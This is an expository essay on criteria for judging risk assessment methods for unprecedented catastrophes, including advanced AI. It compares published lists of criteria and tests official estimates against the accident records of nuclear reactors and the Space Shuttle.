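# Criteria for Good Risk Assessment Methods, Applied to AI and Other Catastrophic Technologies

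## What makes a risk assessment method good: the main lists of criteria

A risk assessment method is a repeatable procedure for identifying possible harms and estimating how likely and how severe they are. Engineers use such methods for nuclear reactors and aircraft, insurers for storms and house fires, and health agencies for epidemics. In the 2020s, governments and AI companies began assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. The harms that worry people most about these systems, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, have never happened.

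An insurer with a bad risk assessment method finds out within a few years, because claims exceed premiums. Estimates of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe can't be corrected this way, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a bad one. People who rely on these estimates need other reasons to trust the method, and since about 1980 several groups of researchers and officials have proposed lists of criteria.

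### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Many risk analysts start from a definition that came out of work on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and a measure of the damage xᵢ, and the risk R is the whole table:

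R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

With the rows sorted from least damage to most, adding up the probabilities from the bottom gives, at each row, the probability of suffering at least that much damage. Plotting these totals on a graph produces a "risk curve". The best-known examples are in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, including curves for deaths from air crashes and dam failures.

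A simpler definition makes risk the product of probability and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and the choice of definition matters a good deal for catastrophes. Suppose one kind of accident kills one person every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but no regulator would treat them alike. A table or curve that shows probability and consequence separately preserves this difference.

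A hazard is a source of possible damage, and harm is the damage itself. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Safeguards explain the difference. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is safer than one who does not. In terms of the table, a hazard is the list of scenarios and damages without the column of probabilities. Much testing of AI systems measures hazards in this sense. For example, a test may show that a model can give useful advice on growing a virus. Assessing the risk also requires estimating who would ask, what would stop them and how many would succeed.

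### Chance and ignorance

It is not obvious what a probability means for an event that has never occurred. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, from probability, which measures somebody's state of knowledge. To fix the scale, they imagine a blindfolded person drawing from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that person has in drawing number 632 or lower. Two people who share this scale can use it for one-off events, for which they have no frequencies. On this view, a shortage of data does not justify avoiding probability, since probability is the tool for handling that shortage.

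Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in which some people put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. This difference comes from the observers' evidence rather than their temperament. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities.

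The same pair of ideas yields two kinds of uncertainty, which analysts now call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation: someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how the next toss will fall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when someone picks up a strange coin and does not know whether it is fair. Enough tosses would cure the second complaint and never the first. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition has room for both. In place of one number for how often a scenario occurs, the analyst gives a probability curve over its possible frequencies φᵢ:

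R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

The result is a family of risk curves, which could show, for example, that the analyst is 90% confident that accidents killing a thousand people or more happen no more often than once every 10,000 years. Most of the uncertainty about an unprecedented catastrophe is epistemic, and a single figure does not show it.

A further criterion is completeness, or how fully an assessment covers the ways the harm could happen. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so every analysis omits some. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can add a row for "other" scenarios to the table of scenarios and estimate its probability from evidence, as they do for every other row.

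### Sound methods, right estimates, acceptable risks

People who disagree about a risk often disagree about different things. One person doubts the assessment method, another doubts a number it produced, and a third thinks the risk is too high or the precautions too expensive, whatever the number is.

A single event usually tells us little about a risk assessment method, because a sound method can give a wrong estimate when its input failure rates are wrong, and a worthless one can be right by luck. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 10% and it rains, the forecaster may still be excellent. A single event is more informative when the estimated probability was extremely low. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa,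 killing 111 people. Aviation officials spoke of a one-in-a-billion event. In *The Failure of Risk Management*, Hubbard (2009) advises us to suspect the calculation when somebody gives such odds for something that has just happened. Three independent failures would have been almost impossible, but all three systems had lines near the tail engine, so one event could destroy them together. This is called a common cause failure, or in Hubbard's wording a "common mode failure".

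Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate question. Kaplan and Garrick point out that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes a risk only in return for some benefit, and not even then if the same benefit is available more safely or if a small expense would reduce the risk. The size of a risk therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the risk is worth taking. An AI company that calls the risk from its model "acceptable" is also making a claim about benefits and alternatives, and even a perfect estimate of the risk would not establish that claim.

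### Three criteria and the errors they guard against

When the harm is rare or unprecedented, three criteria for the soundness of a method matter most.

People should be able to compare the method's results with observation. Gathering evidence that the results match the world is called validation. When people can't check the whole method, they may still be able to check one part of it, which is called a component test. A method that fails this criterion can be wrong for decades without anyone noticing.

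The method should also use probabilistic techniques that have worked in other fields. The best known is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an accident into events, give each event a probability and combine these using the rules of probability. This procedure can introduce its own errors, such as treating an aircraft's three hydraulic systems as independent when one engine failure can disable them all.

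Finally, a method should make it possible to find and correct errors in the expert judgement it uses. Every assessment of a novel harm relies on such judgement, and experts are often overconfident. If their errors go uncorrected, the bias of one person or a whole profession enters the result and is treated as data. One remedy is to check experts' calibration, for example whether events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Another is structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining their estimates.

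A method from a small industry case fails on all three counts. Hubbard's opening chapter, *Healthy Skepticism for Risk Management*, describes a conference in October 2007 at which a chemical engineer presented a large drug company's new method for assessing the risk of outsourcing production to China. A team scored each option from 1 to 5 on indicators such as "proven technical proficiency", multiplied each score by a weight between 0.1 and 1.0, and added up the results. A total over 20 might mean that the company should look for an alternative, and a total from 10 to 19 that it should proceed with extra quality checks. The audience, mostly chemists and engineers who had just attended highly technical sessions, raised none of their usual objections. When Hubbard asked the speaker, "How do you know it works?", there was a long pause.

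According to Hubbard, nobody had considered the question, although the company could have compared the scores with the number of bad batches. A total of 21.2 is not a probability, and there is no reason to think that a 4 for inspections is twice as bad as a 2. The people who chose the scores also chose the weights, and nobody checked their judgement. Hubbard did not reject the scheme on the spot, since a few more details might have justified it, but it is hard to imagine what those details could have been.

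### Hubbard's tests and the analysis placebo

Of the published lists, Hubbard's comes closest to the three criteria, although his subject is risk management in companies and government departments rather than global catastrophe. He asks of any method whether it works, whether anyone in the organisation would know if it didn't, and what the consequences would be. He thinks most organisations would have bad answers to these questions. He writes that there is no scientific evidence that most of the newer methods outside finance reduce risk or improve decisions, and that some add errors of their own. For most users he recommends better quantitative analysis, and his book has chapters on simulation, the limits of expert knowledge and calibrating probabilities. Hubbard is not a neutral judge, since he developed a quantitative method of his own in 1994. But his questions apply equally to quantitative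 methods, and he devotes a chapter to the mistakes quantitative analysts make.

An organisation may find it hard to know whether its risk assessment method works because managers, Hubbard warns, can fall for a "placebo effect". An analysis placebo is a method that raises its users' confidence without improving their decisions. In the worst case, it leads them into a danger they would have avoided without it. A team that spends weeks in workshops, fills in forms and produces a report with numbers in it feels that it has made progress. People also grow somewhat more confident simply by gathering information and talking to colleagues, whether or not their judgement improves. When asked whether the exercise succeeded, the team says yes, perhaps adding that it "built consensus", so a survey of such teams will find that risk management mostly works. Hubbard objects that these surveys are self-assessments,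 and that agreement on a wrong answer only leads an organisation to make mistakes faster.

So evidence that a method works has to come from something other than its users' satisfaction. In *How Do We Know What Works?*, the third chapter of the book, Hubbard asks for an objective measure that outside auditors or others with a stake in the organisation could verify. Few organisations have one. The chapter's second edition cites a survey in which 69% of firms did not try to measure whether their risk management was working.

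*The failure of risk management*, Eight to Late's detailed review of the book, gives four possible measures of this kind: statistics from large samples, direct evidence that the method caught a problem people would otherwise have missed, tests of the method's components, and a check of completeness. The completeness check includes combinations of events that could happen together, like those that brought down flight 232. Large samples are unavailable for a catastrophe that has never happened, which leaves the other three measures, all of them weaker. A method that finds one hidden danger may have overlooked many others, and a method with good components can still be bad if analysts connect them wrongly.

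### What the other lists add

Almost thirty years before Hubbard, a group of psychologists and decision analysts wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on how a society should decide which technological risks to accept. They compared three approaches: professional judgement, in which technical experts devise the solution; "bootstrapping", in which historical precedents guide the next decision; and formal analysis, in which analysts model the problem and calculate the best choice. They rated these approaches against seven objectives. A good approach is comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation by outsiders, politically acceptable and compatible with existing institutions, and it helps people learn from one decision to the next. They found that no approach was infallible, and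 they recommended using several together.

Their list differs from Hubbard's because they were judging ways of reaching a decision, which involves politics and institutions as well as estimating the risk. Conduciveness to learning is perhaps the most useful addition, since a society that makes many such decisions can learn from each one if someone keeps track. Fischhoff and colleagues also warned that even the most knowledgeable experts may not fully understand a new hazard, and that people outside the field sometimes have information the experts lack.

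In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared seven methods for estimating the risk of human extinction, from simply asking people for a number to simulating large sets of possible worlds. They complained that none of the alarming estimates then in circulation rested on a rigorous method suited to the purpose. Their criteria included how much effort a method takes, whether it can represent extinction itself and use scientific estimates of contributing events, how transparent its inputs and outputs are, how academics and policymakers regard it, how easy it is to explain to outsiders, and how accurate it has been in other contexts. The last criterion is a modest form of validation, since nobody can check a method's accuracy on human extinction. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods.

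Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) took that evaluation as their starting point and surveyed what researchers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the collapse of civilisation, had actually done. Of the 66 sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to specific models, data or arguments. Every source on the threat from AI was in this group. They judged ten kinds of method by four criteria, each with three parts:

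- Rigour is the ability to draw on a wide range of evidence and expertise, to turn it into a judgement by suitable means, and to take in new information.
- Uncertainty concerns whether users can state their confidence, whether the method ignores or compounds sources of uncertainty, and whether it helps to overcome bias.
- Accessibility depends on the time, the expertise and the other resources that a small research group would need.
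- Utility means credibility with scientists and others, useful numbers, and insight into how to manage the risk.

No method did well on every criterion. Adapting an existing large-scale model, such as a climate model, scored High on rigour, handling of uncertainty and utility, but Very Low on accessibility. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with probabilities that allow for dependence between them, did nearly as well but were also hard to use. Techniques for improving expert judgement were hard to use too. One example is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Individual opinion scored High on accessibility, Very Low on handling of uncertainty and poorly on the rest. Weighting experts by their past performance, as Roger Cooke's method does, scored no better than a plain survey, because nobody can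 test an expert's record on events without precedent.

These ratings are less useful than the criteria and deserve some caution. They are informal, the raters did not always agree, and the scores are not based on any comparison of the methods' accuracy. The ratings are themselves unstructured expert opinion, a method that Beard and colleagues rate low.

The most recent list comes from governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists being actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible as aims for assessments. "Iterative" means repeated at regular intervals, both before and after a system's release, which suits a technology that changes every few months. "Reproducible" means that different teams using the same method on the same system reach similar results. None of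 the older lists includes this criterion, but the case for it is strong. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The joint statement also says that estimates should be "falsifiable", but it does not explain how. Showing that a model can perform a task falsifies the claim that it cannot. An estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand is much harder to falsify, because both that estimate and one ten times lower would lead us to expect a century without catastrophe. The document does not cover probabilistic techniques or errors in expert judgement, and it leaves each member of the network free to adapt its assessments, so it is best read as a declaration of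 shared aims.

The table shows which criteria each list contains, in the list's own terms or a close paraphrase. A dash means the list does not include that criterion.

| Criterion | Fischhoff and colleagues | Hubbard | Tonn and Stiefel | Beard and colleagues | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with observation | – | evidence that it works | accuracy in other contexts | – | falsifiable estimates |
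| Established probabilistic methods | logical soundness (in part) | quantitative analysis | use of scientific estimates (in part) | rigour (in part) | – |
| Correction of expert error | – | calibration | – | overcoming bias | – |
| Completeness | comprehensiveness | completeness, according to Eight to Late | modelling extinction itself (in part) | range of evidence (in part) | comprehensive |
| Checking by outsiders | openness to evaluation | verification by auditors | transparency | – | transparent, reproducible |
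| Low cost and effort | practicality | – | effort required | accessibility | – |
| Use in decisions | institutional compatibility | better decisions | utility for policy | utility | actionable |
| Acceptance by others | political acceptability | – | credibility | credibility | multistakeholder |
| Learning and revision | conduciveness to learning | – | – | new information | iterative |

Every list includes usefulness in decisions in some form. Two also include the correction of expert error, but the list that governments wrote for AI does not, although AI is the field in which assessors had relied most heavily on opinion.

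### Baum's reply: severity, effort and the need for numbers

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), answered Beard, Rowe and Fox in the same year. Baum admired the survey but thought that it had separated two things that belong together. Beard and colleagues had set out to examine only the probability of existential hazards and had left severity aside. But an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is severe enough, as Baum explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, so the probability already contains a judgement about severity. In symbols:

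P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂, where P₂ = P(S ≥ T)

Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, S is the severity of that event if it happens, and T is the threshold, which Baum takes from Beard and colleagues as the collapse of civilisation. If the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10%, and the chance that such a war would end civilisation were 5%, the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be 0.5%. Reporting the 10% as the existential risk would overstate it by a factor of twenty. The two factors also require different research, because P₁ depends on the causes of war and P₂ on how well survivors would cope with the aftermath. Most of the studies in the survey had estimated only P₁, so in Baum's view they had not estimated existential risk.

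Baum seems to be right on this point. Beard and colleagues had themselves warned that many of their sources left severity undetermined, and they had defined risk as probability multiplied by expected severity, the formula that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. In a short rejoinder, they welcomed most of what Baum said but added that a term like "existential catastrophe" is partly normative. Deciding where T lies requires a value judgment about how bad an outcome must be to count, which measurement can't settle.

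Baum also noticed that methods that scored well on rigour, uncertainty and utility scored badly on accessibility, and the reverse. This pattern holds for most of the ten methods, with at least one exception, since weighting experts by their records scored badly on everything. Good risk analysis takes a lot of resources, and GCRI sees no shortcut. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off but replied that the field was far from the point where researchers would have to choose, because many could improve both the rigour and the ease of their work at once. The original survey supports this reply, as it found that researchers had often failed to explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, although doing so would have taken almost no effort.

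The remaining disagreement is about whether to quantify risks at all. Baum argues that a number matters only if it affects a decision. People should take any action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, whatever the size of the risk, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Beard and colleagues had argued that people must quantify risks when they set priorities or trade one risk against another, as with research that could both prevent pandemics and cause them. The two positions are compatible, but few proposals for reducing the risk from AI are free of drawbacks, so Baum's exemption will not often apply to them.

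### Where the criteria conflict

The most visible conflict between criteria is between effort and quality, but candour about uncertainty can also make an assessment less credible. Beard and colleagues report that people seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a careful one with proper margins of error, and that researchers keep quiet about their doubts and reasoning for fear of looking weak or mistaken. An assessor who wants to be useful to a minister therefore has a motive to be less honest about uncertainty.

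Openness conflicts with security because a full account of how an AI system might help someone make a pathogen would itself be a hazard. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes accepts that assessors may have to protect sensitive information. It makes the same allowance for commercial secrets, which is harder to justify. When assessors withhold either kind of information, outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

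Reproducibility can also conflict with accuracy. Any team that had learned the rules might have gotten the same total from the drug company's scoring sheet, and the sheet could still have been useless. Agreement between teams is evidence that a procedure is clear, but only observation can show whether its results are accurate.

Completeness also conflicts with ease of use in decisions. An official who must permit or forbid something would like one number and one threshold. Kaplan and Garrick describe how to get the number by weighting each level of damage and taking an average, but they advise caution because averaging discards so much information. Two designs may have risk curves that cross, one with more frequent small accidents and the other with a greater chance of a huge one. The average will rank them, but the ranking depends on the weights.

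Someone has to choose the weights and the method. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that choosing a method is "a political decision" that carries a message about "who should rule and what should matter". Each approach attends to some features of a problem and neglects others, so it favours particular interests and answers. For example, professional judgement puts technical experts in charge, reliance on precedent favours risks that a society has already tolerated, and formal analysis favours whatever its users can count and those who can afford analysts. Often, they add, the decisive step comes before any calculation, when somebody decides which options and consequences to consider. They thought the search for an "objective method" was doomed and liable to blind the searchers to their own assumptions about values.

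This only partly conflicts with Kaplan and Garrick's claim that two rational people with the same evidence must agree about a risk. Their claim holds once the parties have agreed which scenarios to list and how to measure damage, and they concede that acceptability also depends on costs and benefits. Fischhoff and colleagues are mostly concerned with those prior agreements, but they also argue that values influence which facts people look for and how they interpret them, so even people who sincerely try to separate fact from value often cannot do so cleanly. In practice, the parties to a dispute over a new technology also hardly ever have the same evidence, especially when one of them built the technology.

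Their argument does not imply that all methods are equally good. Choosing to count deaths but not lost liberties, or to look five years ahead rather than fifty, is a value judgement. But whether events that an expert rates at 10% happen about a tenth of the time is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on who chose the expert.

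## Comparing estimates with observed accidents

The simplest way to check a risk estimate is to count accidents. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle both ran long enough for this check, and in both cases important official estimates were too low. How far off they were depends partly on what one counts.

### From a predicted rate to an expected number

Suppose a method predicts r accidents per year of operation, and the machines in question have run for T years in all. On average we should then expect rT accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them:

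P(k) = e^(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

The chance of k or more is 1 minus the chances of 0, 1 and so on up to k − 1.

If the predicted rate is one accident in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), we should expect 0.5 accidents in 10,000 reactor-years. The chance of no accidents is 60.7%, exactly one is 30.3%, exactly two is 7.6%, and three or more is about 1.4%. If three accidents have happened, either the operators were very unlucky or the prediction was too low.

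This 1.4% is the chance of such a record if the prediction is right, not the chance that the prediction is right. Calculating the latter requires deciding how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the record, then updating by Bayes' theorem, as Raju did in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). Raju starts from a flat distribution, in which every rate is equally plausible. In the example, this gives a chance of about 0.2% that the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or lower. Though it sounds neutral, a flat distribution favors higher rates, giving those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 ten times the weight of those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In this example, that affects the exact percentage more than the conclusion about the prediction.

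A record without accidents is also evidence, though weaker than people tend to think. If each of n trials has a chance p of an accident, the chance of no accidents is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So n trials without an accident rule out only risks above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing at that confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 years without an accident.

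A fleet of 400 reactors could accumulate those 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years, but some designers claim far lower accident rates. Raju cites the French company Areva's estimate that core damage in its European Pressurised Reactor would occur at a rate of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. To confirm that figure, 400 such reactors would have to run for more than 10,000 years without an accident.

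### Which reactors and which accidents?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a US commercial reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. It calculated this figure from the failure rates of parts, using diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A critical review in 1978 weakened confidence in the result. The estimate faced its first serious test in 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

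Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. They also note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. But the factor of four is a fairer comparison, because ending the count soon after an accident inflates the rate.

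Other analysts get very different rates from the same history. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collected estimates that appeared after Fukushima and ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. They were writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), after critics had cited such figures to attack its use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The estimates differ partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive list of core-damage accidents, as Raju points out, so each author has to compile one.

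The table compares the 1975 prediction with six ways of counting. The last column applies the Poisson formula to each. Two rows use 2011 figures from the analyst Cochran, which Siu and colleagues report.

| Reactors and accidents included | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors: Three Mile Island | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
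| World: the three famous accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| World commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| World commercial reactors, with Fukushima as three (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |
| World, including some early and experimental reactors (Cochran) | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,309 | 1 in 3 billion |
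| Boiling-water reactors with the same types of containment as Fukushima (Cochran) | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 633 | 1 in 7,500 |

Some of the spread comes from lesser accidents. Raju leaves out experimental reactors but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. About 50 kg of fuel melted in the 1969 accident. It is doubtful that the Reactor Safety Study was predicting events of that kind. Risk analysts usually use "core damage" to mean a state in which the fuel could seriously affect public health if its radioactive material escaped. Some studies have used the stricter condition that much of the fuel melts and breaks through the reactor vessel. Raju admits that the list is "somewhat subjective".

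The choice of reactors matters as much. The 1975 study covered American plants, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet design and Soviet management. Siu and colleagues object that all the worldwide rates treat reactors as interchangeable, although estimates from plant studies within the United States alone differ by more than a factor of ten. The American record of one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is reasonably consistent with the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000. But one accident is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Siu and colleagues calculate that the true American rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. Narrowing the population can also raise the rate, as in the last row, where the analyst picked out a class of reactors after the accident had happened to three of them.

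Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents, because each of the three reactors also contributed its own years of operation to the total. This is correct for estimating the average accident rate per reactor, but not for the Poisson test. The test assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. The figure of 1 in 700,000 therefore exaggerates the evidence, and the rows that count Fukushima as one accident better show how surprised we should be.

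Later plant studies show a similar gap. Siu and colleagues gathered recent estimates for 61 American reactors, which ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a mean near 1 in 20,000. The mean matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, since the earlier study did not quantify core damage from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant. It is 2 to 40 times lower than all the post-Fukushima statistical estimates in their survey. Siu and colleagues consider worldwide statistics too coarse for regulating a particular plant, but concede that a large discrepancy should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that plant studies are least reliable when they estimate the overall level of risk, and that they need to be used alongside statistics from experience.

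This suggests that the 1975 study was too optimistic, probably by a single-digit factor. That is not a bad result for a first attempt at estimating something so rare, but the figure would have misled a regulator who took it literally.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers' estimates were much less accurate. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights killed their crews, Challenger in 1986, on the 25th mission, and Columbia in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely such a failure was. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and management said 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer,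 Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, put the estimate before Challenger at 1 in 10,000, still far below the engineers' figure.

NASA had better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. Yet for a mission carrying plutonium, NASA disregarded the boosters' record and assumed a risk of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 based on "engineering judgment", as Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Officials argued that the earlier failures involved uncrewed rockets, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was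 "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

The Shuttle's flight record could not have supported such low estimates. Before Challenger there had been 24 successful flights, which by the rule of three ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight. Feynman notes that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, no practical number of tests could establish it, even if every flight were perfect.

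Benjamin and colleagues list further estimates by outside analysts in a longer version of their paper. The J. H. Wiggins company relied on engineering judgement for its 1982 estimate, while R. K. Weatherwax made more use of data in 1983. NASA produced partial PRAs in the 1990s. The table compares these estimates with the final total of two losses.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
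|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |
| Working engineers, after Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| NASA, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 | 47% |

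Two losses are enough to reject management's figure and are strong evidence against the Wiggins estimate, but they are not enough to choose among the other estimates. Even Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35, the most pessimistic, is compatible with the record, because it implies a 26% chance of two losses or fewer. It also has the best claim to be a real prediction, since Weatherwax made it before either accident. Feynman collected the engineers' figures after the first accident, when the loss was fresh in people's minds.

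For the same reason, the close fit of the 2009 estimate proves little. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They found that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights by then, or 1 in 65. But their team built the model knowing about both accidents. The estimate was also for the Shuttle as it was in 2009, after many repairs, while the flight record included the early years. If the early Shuttle was much more dangerous, the two numbers should differ.

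NASA soon concluded that it had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied the late model to the Shuttle's earlier configurations to estimate the risk at each stage. Orr (2015) quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. A few flights into the programme, the estimate was 1 in 10. At that level of risk, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 8%. John Shannon, then the Shuttle programme manager, said in an interview posted on collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time". That is true of the exact figure, but NASA could have seen that the boosters' history suggested a much higher risk than 1 in 100,000.

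To see whether a proper PRA could have found the danger beforehand, Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of Challenger and Columbia from the retrospective model. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would then have shown. This factor rests on one author's adjustments to the model, so it compares two calculations rather than a calculation with observation. If it is roughly right, a PRA in 1985 would have put the risk at about 1 in 50, which was too low by a factor of five, while management's estimate was too low by a factor of ten thousand.

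Analyses done after an accident were also too optimistic. Williams, Ross and Nieberding observe in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that the risk estimates in PRAs from the 1990s were still many times lower than the retrospective risk, and they attribute much of this to the neglect of human error. Estimates can also be too pessimistic. Jones describes a NASA analysis that put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, yet Apollo lost no astronauts in space. The NASA administrator had stopped the risk assessments because he feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and Apollo's success then seemed to justify doing without them.

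### Did the accidents make the machines safer?

Defenders of low estimates can reasonably reply that all these counts may overstate today's risk, because engineers study accidents and fix their causes. Siu and colleagues make this argument for reactors, pointing to the many changes after Three Mile Island. They note that plant studies from the mid-1990s implied a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, twice the recent figure. This fall doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from the disputed method and partly reflects changes in modelling.

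The accident record provides an independent test of the estimates. By Raju's count, reactors worldwide had accumulated about 5,100 reactor-years by 1989, and five of the accidents on the list had happened by then. About 9,500 reactor-years followed without another, until three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one event, there was one accident in about 10,200 reactor-years from 1989 to the end of 2012, which is quite compatible with a rate of 1 in 20,000. Dividing the record just after an accident exaggerates the contrast between the two periods, but some improvement seems real. Even so, the 9,500 accident-free reactor-years were only weak evidence of a low accident rate, since by the rule of three they exclude only rates above about 1 in 3,200.

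Fewer accidents may also not mean fewer catastrophes. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 nuclear accidents of all sizes and allowed for the industry's responses to earlier disasters. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports that accidents had become much less frequent because the industry had suppressed moderate-to-large events, but that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were still more likely than not to happen once or twice a century. A note on the same research, SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, adds that the accident rate had already been dropping from the 1960s until Chernobyl, so a falling rate can precede a major disaster.

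Raju goes further and claims to rule out the low figures for new designs even if safety has improved exponentially. Allowing for such improvement and counting Fukushima as a single event, Raju puts the probability that Areva's figure is right at about 1 in 100 billion. But Raju assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Under that limit, a current accident rate consistent with the number of past accidents can be only about twelve times lower than the historical average, whereas Areva's figure is more than 500 times lower. The assumption therefore excludes most of the improvement Areva claims before any evidence is considered. None of the accidents happened in Areva's new reactors, which have hardly run, so the accident record can neither refute nor support Areva's figure.

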